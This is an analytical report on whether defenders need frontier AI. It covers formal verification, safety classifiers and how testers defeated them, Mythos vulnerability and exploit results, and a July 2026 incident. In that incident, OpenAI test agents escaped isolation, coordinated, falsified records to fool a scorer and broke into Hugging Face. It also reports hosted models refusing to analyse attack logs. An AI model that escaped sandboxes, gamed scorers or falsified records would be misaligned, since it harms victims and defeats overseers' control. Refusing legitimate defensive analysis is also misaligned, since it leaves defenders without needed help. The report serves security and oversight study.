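A more practical way to demand proof of safety is to use a proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. The test works regardless of how the proof was found, even if its author can't be trusted.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code in 2009, and the proof covered 7,500 of them. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code. People wrote it by hand and a machine checked it. The whole project, including design and programming, took about 25 person-years. The proof also has to change when the kernel does, and Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team kept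 it current as the system's requirements, design and code evolved.

Some evidence suggests that this effort reduces errors. The seL4 website cites a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Researchers used about six years of processor time to look for cases in which CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof, produced wrong code. They found none in the version under development in early 2011, though every other compiler they tested produced wrong code.

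Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* warns that a formal proof establishes exactly what was stated, which may differ from what was meant. If a specification doesn't forbid something dangerous, a program can do it and still satisfy the proof. Flaws can also lie outside what the proof covers. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code are correct and that the hardware works properly and hasn't been tampered with. The seL4 team advises anyone worried about the proof to worry about these assumptions instead. Attackers would do well to target them too, but defenders have far less to examine in a short list of assumptions than in thousands of lines of code.

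Li and colleagues name automatically checkable mathematical proofs among the training signals behind recent progress in AI, because a developer can reward a model for a correct proof without a person reading it. If models can write proofs about software equally well, they could do most of the work that went into those 200,000 lines. A small organisation could then take a proof from a frontier model it does not trust, run it through a simple checker and rely on the result. It would still depend on someone else's frontier model for the proof, but it would not need an equally capable guardian to check it.

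People would still have to decide what to prove. Describing exactly what an ordinary program should do can take as much work as writing it, and nobody knows how to specify formally that an AI's advice will not help someone build a weapon. A dishonest model that helps write the specification could also leave a gap that the proof checker would not detect.

### Locks that need no intelligence

Blocking can take even less computation, because a barrier can work without understanding the attacker. A 128-bit encryption key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. A machine that tried 10^18 keys a second would need about 10^13 years to try them all. On average it would find the key in half that time, which is still several hundred times the age of the universe. Someone with the key can decrypt a message in a fraction of a second. If attackers' computers became 1,000 times faster, adding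 ten bits to the key would more than cancel the gain.

This calculation covers only guessing the key. Nobody has proved that the usual encryption methods have no mathematical shortcut, and an attacker can also get around the encryption, for example by stealing the key or exploiting a flaw in the program that uses it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used stolen credentials. A more capable attacker is better at all of these, so encryption reduces what the guardian has to protect but doesn't determine how capable it must be to protect the rest.

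### Small filters in front of large models

Filters on AI models have to detect harmful requests and answers from the text, without a proof or a secret key. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a useful test of how small such a filter can be. The company trains them on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. They are mainly meant to stop people from extracting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

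In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built filters from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In an automated test with attacks kept out of the training data, the system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the filters. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing to run.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), needs much less computation. A linear probe first screens every exchange by calculating a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model has already produced internally. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second filter based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model, the system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Some of these may have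 been harmful, so the rate of false refusals could be lower.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat this system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. The system needed 3.5% of the computing used by the previous generation of filters, but this figure does not measure its computing relative to the guarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe for an open model with 27 billion parameters would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with four billion parameters would take about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

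These are strong results for a weak guardian, although Anthropic was testing its own product and only against questions about a few kinds of weapon. Expert testers outside the main programme defeated an intermediate version with substantial effort. The probe also needs little compute, partly because the larger model has already done most of the interpretation of the text. A developer or anyone running an open-weight model can use this information, but an outside defender facing somebody else's AI cannot.

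Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, some specially built models would defeat any prompt filter that runs much faster than the models do. No such filter can therefore be guaranteed to work for every model, but the proof doesn't establish how often filters fail on ordinary models. Ball and colleagues also question Bengio's view that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, asking why anyone would use the untrusted agent if a trustworthy system that capable existed.

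## In computer security, does defence need the strongest model?

Software defenders have to find a flaw, confirm that it is real and serious, write a patch (a change to the code that removes it) and get the patch onto every machine that runs the program. Sometimes they also build an exploit, a working attack, to prove that the flaw is dangerous. An attacker only has to find an unpatched flaw, or read about one, and exploit it. Evidence from 2026 suggests that a frontier model helps most with finding subtle flaws and building exploits, and makes little difference to how quickly people install patches.

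Much of this evidence comes from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and from security companies that tried to repeat Claude Mythos Preview's results with cheaper models.

### Finding flaws

Project Glasswing had found 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May 2026, six weeks after it began, and several partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical in severity.

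These totals don't show how many of the flaws a weaker model would have missed. Firefox provides a better comparison because its maker, Mozilla, searched for flaws with two different models. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. It may also have searched harder the second time, so the model may not explain the whole difference.

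By contrast, Mythos reported five flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, confirmed one of them and rated it low severity. Other AI tools had already searched cURL for flaws, and it does far fewer things than a browser, so there may have been little left to find.

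XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, compared Mythos Preview with other models on its own test of how well they attack websites, and called it a "significant step up over all existing models". Mythos Preview had a large lead over GPT-5.5 when both had to work from source code alone. But XBOW also found that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most work.

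Three other companies tested whether publicly available models would find the flaws Anthropic had publicised. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes flaws, Semgrep sells code scanners, and Vidoc Security sells a product that competes with both. All three would benefit if customers decided they needed a good harness more than Mythos. All three tested models on the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD and on a 17-year-old flaw that let an outsider take complete control of some machines running FreeBSD, another operating system.

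In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reports giving eight small or cheap models only the function containing each flaw and some background on what the code did. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens, while Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model explained it fully, even though the prompt hinted at which behaviour of the code to consider.

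Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a harder test, in which five models had to find the vulnerability in a whole file without hints. Three were leading commercial models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Each model had eight attempts, but none fully identified either of the two flaws tested. They did better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports better results with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which ran inside a free coding agent. Vidoc chose the file, the model divided it into parts, and a separate agent examined each part and could consult the rest of the code. Both models found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. They had only partial success with flaws in the video software FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library.

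| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, eight small or cheap models | The faulty function, background and, for OpenBSD, a hint | All eight models found it | One model explained it fully |
| Semgrep, five models, eight attempts each | The whole file | Two of 40 attempts put the right function first, with a partial explanation | One of 40 attempts put the right function first, with a partial explanation |
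| Semgrep, same models | The faulty function | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 partly explained it in every attempt | Opus 4.6 explained it fully once in eight attempts, GPT-5.4 never |
| Vidoc Security, two models, three runs each | The file, which the model divided into parts | Both models found it in every run | Opus 4.6 found it in every run, GPT-5.4 in none |

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file attempts but found it in all three of Vidoc's runs. The two companies scored answers differently, but the main difference was in how the harness divided the work. A good harness can apparently make up for some of the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

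The tests are less informative about searching a large program from scratch, because every model received at least the right file. Fort accepts that his results are an upper bound on what the same models would achieve without help. Vidoc's scans cost less than $30 per file, but scanning a program with 10,000 files at $30 each would cost $300,000, and somebody would have to check the false alarms. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were among the best models on general sale at the time, so their success is weak evidence about models far behind the frontier.

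A later test used flaws chosen independently of Mythos's findings. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested 17 model set-ups on four programs with 144 known flaws of one kind, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. Mythos found 20 flaws (13.9%) and came 15th. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found 16% for $4.29 per run, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2% for $22.23.

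The comparison is unfair to Mythos in some ways, because Semgrep could use it only inside Anthropic's own harness, which looks for many kinds of flaw, and scored its answers by a different method. But the test also gave strong evidence that the choice of harness matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as many flaws with the best of three harnesses as with the worst. Semgrep's own harness reached 72.2%, though the company wants its product to do well.

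A defender could run GLM-5.2 five times for the price of one run of Opus 5. If each run had an independent 16% chance of finding each flaw, five runs would find about 58% of the flaws. In practice, different runs probably find many of the same flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so the gain would be smaller. Repeated runs would also produce more false alarms.

### Confirming that a flaw is real and serious

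A model that reports a flaw in everything it reads would pass many of these tests, so after publishing his results, Fort gave seven of the models the FreeBSD function with the flaw fixed. In three runs each, six of them reported a flaw at least once, and three did so every time. Cheap models may be good enough to list possible flaws, but a defender who relies on them needs some other way to rule out false alarms.

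More capable models are not always better at confirming flaws. Fort also tested more than 25 models on a short program that looks vulnerable but discards the dangerous input before using it. The model with 3.6 billion active parameters got it right, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.5 got it wrong. This suggests that general capability is a poor guide to which model to use, though one simple puzzle doesn't establish that small models are better at this task.

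Mythos Preview did fairly well at identifying real flaws. By 22 May, outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model rated as high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The model may have been less accurate on the unchecked flaws. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that the firms probably did not review a random sample.

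The model's severity ratings were much less reliable. Mythos had rated eight of 27 published flaws with official identifiers as critical, and reviewers kept that rating for only one. In one case, the model described an attacker taking control of other customers' tasks in a program called Temporal. Its developers rated the flaw as low severity because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A stronger model might make fewer of these mistakes, but source code doesn't show how people install a program or whom they trust with its passwords. A weaker model with that information could judge severity better.

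People are still doing much of the checking, and they can't keep up. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November, and outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about a sixth. They judged 94.2% of those to be real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that developers do not intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026), so the share of useful reports is lower.

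Anthropic has also started sending unchecked reports to developers who ask for them, which leaves the checking to the developers. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 by October. In November, Stenberg said he had received 45 reports about cURL through Glasswing and analysed 34. Nineteen of those were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

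### Building exploits

The gap between frontier and older models is clearest in writing exploits. Anthropic took 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript code in web pages, and gave each model five attempts at each flaw. According to Help Net Security, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of its 250 attempts and Opus 4.6 in two.

The test was easier than a real attack. Every attempt started from a known crash, and Anthropic had removed the browser's other defences, including the sandbox that isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. Anthropic also designed and ran the test itself. But these conditions were the same for both models, so they don't explain why one did 90 times as well as the other.

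ExploitBench, an academic test, supports the same conclusion. It measures how far a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome. Mythos reached the most serious level, full control, on 16 to 18 of them, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Anthropic supported the development of this test too, so it is not entirely independent.

AISLE and Vidoc have no comparable results. AISLE asked its models to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not run anything, and none of the models came up with the method Mythos used. Vidoc did not try to build exploits. Fort accepts that building them may depend more on frontier models, but argues that defenders need to do so less often than they need to find, confirm and fix flaws.

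A defender can fix a flaw without exploiting it. A hospital that installs every update does not need to know which of them closed a dangerous hole. Exploits become more useful when defenders have more flaws than they can fix, because a working exploit identifies a flaw that should be fixed early. A defender without a frontier model can instead use rules of thumb, such as fixing machines that face the internet first, but will sometimes fix harmless flaws before dangerous ones.

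Attackers can also use a frontier model on flaws that are already public. The Atlantic Council reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A defender doesn't need an equally capable model to stop these attacks, because installing the patches closes the flaws. But the defender has much less time to install them.

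### Writing and installing patches

Project Glasswing has fallen furthest behind on patching. Anthropic estimated in May that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some developers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

The May figure understates progress. Developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the reports were recent. Anthropic also thought it had missed some patches that developers released without announcing them. Even so, it described the security world as already overloaded and said its own reports were adding to the problem.

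The backlog has grown since then. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws of every severity and developers had patched 97 of them, as *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded at the time. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 projects, and developers had patched 629. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. Some of those will turn out to be false alarms.

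Even the number of patches is uncertain. Poireault reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger in November. He had found a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard listed 421 patches and the ledger 202. By either count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

The bottleneck is largely a shortage of people. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers, many of them volunteers. A stronger model could write patches, but someone who knows the program still has to decide whether a patch breaks anything else.

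Organisations that control their own code have fixed flaws much faster, even with a weaker model. Companies using Anthropic's scanning product fixed more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to the companies fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. The flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the figures are not a fair comparison of the models. Even so, they make it unlikely that patching is slow mainly because defenders lack a better model.

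After the developer releases a patch, every user still has to install it. In October 2026, OpenAI and a group of researchers disclosed a severe flaw, present since 2014, in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reports that American agencies including the NSA and FBI told users to install the patch or take their systems offline. Users can do either without AI, but they need somebody who knows where the organisation runs PHP and has the authority to interrupt a service.

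CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that attackers will exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them if defenders keep working at human speed. It recommends using advanced models to find flaws and help write patches, and giving money and technical help to open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. The money may matter more to a small water company than the choice of model, because a list of flaws is no use without someone to fix them.

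Shared software also helps defenders because somebody only has to find each flaw once. After Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw and OpenBSD's developers fixed it, every user could remove it by installing an update. Software that only one organisation uses benefits less, since outsiders have no reason to search it and often cannot see the code. But its owner may be able to pay for a frontier model's findings. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes scans by a later Mythos model for customers who cannot use the model directly.

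### What attackers and defenders pay

Automated patching was already cheap before Mythos. In 2025, seven teams entered systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. The systems had to work without human help to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. They found 54 of these flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

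Those systems used models now well behind the frontier, which is evidence that defenders don't need the strongest model to write a patch. But planted flaws may be easier than those that have survived decades of inspection, and a patch that passes the competition's tests may not satisfy the people who maintain the program. Using Mythos to find a flaw worth acting on costs a few thousand dollars, according to Help Net Security, and the flaw may still turn out not to be serious.

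Comparing the cost of one attack with the cost of one patch can be misleading, because the defender has to install patches for every serious flaw on every computer. An attacker might pay $2,000 to exploit a single public flaw, while installing the patch on one computer costs almost nothing, but the defender's total bill can still be higher.

Attackers and defenders differ in their rewards as well as their costs. Smart contracts are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Arthur Gervais and Liyi Zhou, 2025) estimates how much money a flawed contract must hold before scanning contracts with an AI agent is profitable. If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, attackers break even at about $6,000 and defenders at about $60,000.

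The tenfold gap comes from a difference in payoff, not capability. An attacker can take all the money in the contract, whereas a defender who reports the flaw receives a reward of perhaps a tenth of that. If a better model halved the cost of scanning for both sides, the break-even values would fall to $3,000 and $30,000, and scanning contracts worth between those amounts would still be profitable only for attackers.

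The contract's owner is in a better position than a defender working for rewards. If an attacker must scan 1,000 contracts to find one flaw and breaks even at $6,000, it can spend at most $6 per contract. An owner who spends $6 scanning a $6,000 contract removes a one in 1,000 chance of losing all $6,000. That is also worth $6 if an attacker would certainly have found the flaw, so the owner breaks even at the same contract value as the attacker. Where owners can't or won't pay for scans, larger rewards would help more than giving outside defenders a stronger model.

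### When both sides search harder

If attackers and defenders both get better AI models, it is not obvious which side gains. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's formal models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In their account of cyberattacks, an attacker benefits only from flaws that it has found and the defender has not. When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more ways in. Once both search thoroughly, the defender has already fixed nearly every flaw the attacker finds.

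For example, suppose a program has 20 flaws and each side has the same chance of finding each one. The defender patches every flaw it finds, and the two searches are independent. The attacker's chance of finding at least one open flaw is 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20, where x is each side's chance of finding a given flaw:

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of finding an open flaw |
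|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The two sides are equally capable in every row, but the attacker's chance of success varies from 2% to near certainty. Matching the attacker's model therefore doesn't make a defender safe. If both sides go from finding 1% of the flaws to finding half, the defender ends up much worse off.

The defender also has to install patches for the flaws it finds. Suppose the attacker finds m flaws at random and the defender has patched a share p of all flaws. The chance that at least one of the attacker's flaws is still open is 1 − p^m. If the attacker finds ten flaws, patching the first 90% of all flaws lowers this chance from 100% to 65%, and patching another 9% lowers it to about 10%.

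A better attacking model raises m. An attacker who finds 100 flaws instead of ten has a 63% chance of success against a defender who has patched 99% of flaws. To bring this back to about 10%, the defender has to patch 99.9%. If the attacker finds ten times as many flaws, the defender has to leave only a tenth as many open to keep the same odds. A defender with a long list of unpatched flaws can close much of this gap by patching them faster. Once the list is empty, the only way to raise p is to find more flaws, which may take a better model.

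The formula assumes that the flaws an attacker finds are independent, each with the same chance of having been patched. Real flaws don't fit this assumption, because some are harder to find than others. If the defender has patched all but the hardest 1%, an attacker with an older model may find no open flaws, while an attacker with a frontier model may find the ones that remain. The formula would then overstate a weaker defender's risk from ordinary criminals and understate its risk from a leading state.

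There is some evidence that similar models find the same flaws. Poireault reports that Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries in November, and that Anthropic had marked 1,654 of them as duplicates of its other findings. Garrity also found that developers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. If attackers use the same kinds of model as defenders, a defender who searches first and installs the patches in time will close many of the flaws that the attacker would have found.

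Many systems also have several layers of defence, so a single flaw is not always enough to let an attacker in. Suppose an attacker has to get through two barriers and has a 10% chance of getting through each. If the chances are independent, the attacker gets through both 1% of the time. Adding a second barrier can therefore help as much as getting much better at finding flaws. Anthropic recommends measures such as multi-factor authentication, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. The benefit of a second barrier disappears if one mistake opens both, as when the same administrator's account controls them.

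Defenders may also never get almost everything patched, because people keep writing new software. CSIS cites experts who warn that AI introduces new vulnerabilities in more than 10% of the code it writes. If new flaws arrive faster than defenders can find and fix them, p will fall even when the defenders have the best model. Defenders can slow that fall by checking code before they release it, when only they can see the flaws and no user has to install a patch.

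## Have less capable defenders caught frontier AI agents?

Defenders who miss a flaw need to detect attackers who exploit it. In July 2026, Hugging Face used AI-assisted monitoring and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to catch agents running on two of OpenAI's most capable models. This is good evidence that weaker defenders can catch stronger agents, but Hugging Face caught these agents only after they had taken credentials, code and data.

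### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working exploit. It had switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

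OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. Two work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions.

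An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol caused the rest. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one process to administering several clusters of machines.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents read only some records of search queries and five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. But Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the clean-up. The agents had left pieces of test code all over it, which staff could not tell apart from real malware.

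### When it happened

Published accounts disagree about how long the attack lasted, mostly because they start counting at different points. Both companies also revised their statements as they learned more, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, points out. The following dates fit the detailed reports:

| July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet from OpenAI's test environment |
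| 9 | First action that Hugging Face later recovered, on another company's systems |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents in its own systems |
| 20 | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same agents |
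| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The usual figure of four and a half days is counted from 9 July, but the agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems for only about 58 hours of that time. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected them "earlier this week", which suggests that staff noticed on Monday 13 July, about two days after the agents got in.

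Before OpenAI knew it was involved, it also contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI's later technical report, which is probably the better source, gives 17 July.

### How Hugging Face noticed

According to Hugging Face, the language model that sorts its security alerts revealed the intrusion by connecting several of them. Several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but Hugging Face did not connect them in time or treat them as urgent enough, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the Italian technology firm noze. Lee adds that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor on its own for anyone to escalate.

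A more capable model might have made the connection sooner, but so might a simple rule that adds up minor alerts, or a staff member assigned to check them on the Saturday the agents arrived. The delay is therefore weak evidence for the parity claim.

Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and servers, because agents struggle to tell them from real ones. No legitimate user has a reason to use a fake credential, so a basic alarm can detect its use, however capable the intruder is. OpenAI's agents collected and tested dozens of credentials, so a few fakes among them might have exposed the attack earlier.

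Hugging Face deserves more credit for noticing the attack than for ending it. In the timeline that noze summarises, the number of actions fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July, so the attack was already slowing when Hugging Face cut off access. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, but could not establish why. If all 700 agents had kept going, containing them might have been much harder.

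### Working out what had happened

The replay page for Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* counts 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. The agents had encoded much of their traffic, and an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. According to noze, GLM-5.2 helped decode the rest and build a tool for following the agents' steps.

The agents may have been easier to follow than a deliberate attacker. Hugging Face described some of their activity as decoys, but Lee thinks the agents left misleading evidence unintentionally. The agents did try to falsify their own records at OpenAI to deceive the test's scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. An intruder that falsified a victim's logs in the same way could mislead any model that relied on them.

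Hugging Face's logs also covered only part of the incident. To study the agents' side of it, Wijk and colleagues analyzed about 1,300 very long transcripts, using roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, and they still missed a small share of the relevant activity.

Neither company identified the culprit alone. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another online service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the address of one of OpenAI's servers. A criminal group would not have reported the stolen credentials, so a victim of deliberate misuse might never learn which model it had faced.

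### Lack of capability and lack of access

According to noze, the hosted models that refused to analyse the attack data were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, whose safeguards treated analysing an exploit like launching one. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, confirmed to CNBC that Fable 5 was among them, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. He added that the hosted models were also slower and more expensive.

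Some reports give GLM-5.2 too much credit. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) says the company used the model to detect the attack, and Jernite said the model helped contain it. Hugging Face's own disclosure mentions the model only in connection with the analysis. The analysis could still have helped with containment by showing which credentials to replace.

A defender can fail because its model is not good enough, or because the provider will not let it use one that is. Hugging Face had the second problem when frontier models refused to analyse its logs. The incident does not rule out that those models would have analysed the logs better than GLM-5.2 did. But GLM-5.2 decoded the traffic and reconstructed the attack, which may be enough for a defender who needs an answer that day.

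GLM-5.2 is not a weak model, however. Forlini cites a report that it performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, though AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in cyber skills is less favorable. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, which needs less memory, but a school or small clinic would still struggle to run it. Its success is weak evidence of what such organizations could do with a much smaller model.

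Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, which also keeps stolen credentials within their own systems. Lee agrees, and doubts that a provider's process for granting exceptions is an adequate substitute. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further, telling Forlini that "defenders need the same capabilities" as attackers. He has a commercial interest in open models, and his own company detected and analyzed the attack with less capability than the attacker had.

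### OpenAI was slower to notice its own agents

The same agents, and related ones, had been breaking into OpenAI's internal systems for weeks. Their main target was a service from which agents install software. OpenAI had far better access to frontier models than Hugging Face, and it owned the machines on which the agents ran. The two companies' reports allow a comparison of how each break-in came to light:

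| What the agents did | Who noticed | How long it took | What revealed it | Immediate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanged messages through OpenAI's software service from 12 May | A team at OpenAI | About two weeks | The team saw an agent using the messages and the internet | The activity continued |
| Took control of that service on 26 June | OpenAI | One day for the first alert, nine for the full extent | A monitoring tool, then an outage | Staff let the test continue in June, then took the service offline on 5 July |
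| Stored files in a stranger's account at another company from 9 July | OpenAI | About 11 days | An investigation of the agents' files | OpenAI began removing the files |
| Entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July | Hugging Face | About two days | AI-assisted sorting of alerts | Hugging Face cut off access |
| Took control of OpenAI's rebuilt service on 13 July | OpenAI | Six days | A monitoring tool | OpenAI stopped the test |

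In July, Hugging Face noticed a serious break-in faster than OpenAI did, despite having weaker models. The comparison is rough, because the agents behaved differently at the two companies and OpenAI was running a hacking test, so it expected to see hacking. But it shows that having the strongest model is not enough to catch an intruder.

OpenAI's main problem was how it handled its alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. In late June, staff had traced suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to the agents' improvised message board, but decided the test could continue. A more capable detector would have made little difference to that decision.

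OpenAI's coding product already had a second model that can review risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI later tested this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run checked. This suggests that OpenAI could have caught the agents with a system it already owned, though the company calls the experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own product with hindsight.

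### Neither company kept the agents out

Detection and reconstruction came after the damage, so the incident does not show that a weaker guardian can prevent an attack. OpenAI's experience is some evidence that prevention is harder. It rebuilt its software service on 6 July and closed the openings it knew about, but agents reached the internet through the service again within two days. If defenders fix only the flaws an attacker has already used, an agent that can find new ones may always be able to get through.

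That does not show that OpenAI needed a guardian as capable as its agents. It had models of similar ability, and since the incident it has used them to search its most important systems for flaws. The same search in June might have found the openings first, but nobody knows whether a weaker model would have found them too.

Some of the damage at Hugging Face came from ordinary mistakes. noze reports that one shared account had far more rights than it should have, and a single stolen credential for it opened several clusters. Where Hugging Face had set tighter limits, they worked. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a process and tried to read more of the system, but its stolen credential lacked the necessary permissions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attack was new in its speed and autonomy, not in its methods, and recommends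 familiar defences such as limited rights and short-lived credentials. These defences would not have kept out agents that could exploit an unknown flaw, but they could have limited how far the agents got.

### The intrusions that nobody noticed

The known cases are a biased sample, because an intrusion enters the public record only if somebody notices and reports it. Suppose agents carry out 50 noisy intrusions and 50 quiet ones, and defenders notice 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. The record would contain 45 noisy cases and five quiet ones. Defenders would have caught the intruder in every known case, despite missing half of all the intrusions. More capable agents are probably better at staying quiet, so the record may leave out the cases that matter most to the parity claim.

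The July attack was noisy, with thousands of actions in a few days, and its agents had little reason to hide from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes a quieter episode on 26 May, in which other agents used Hugging Face users' exposed credentials to create a repository and run a small program on the platform. OpenAI has found no link between the two, and Hugging Face did not mention the May episode when it disclosed the July intrusion.

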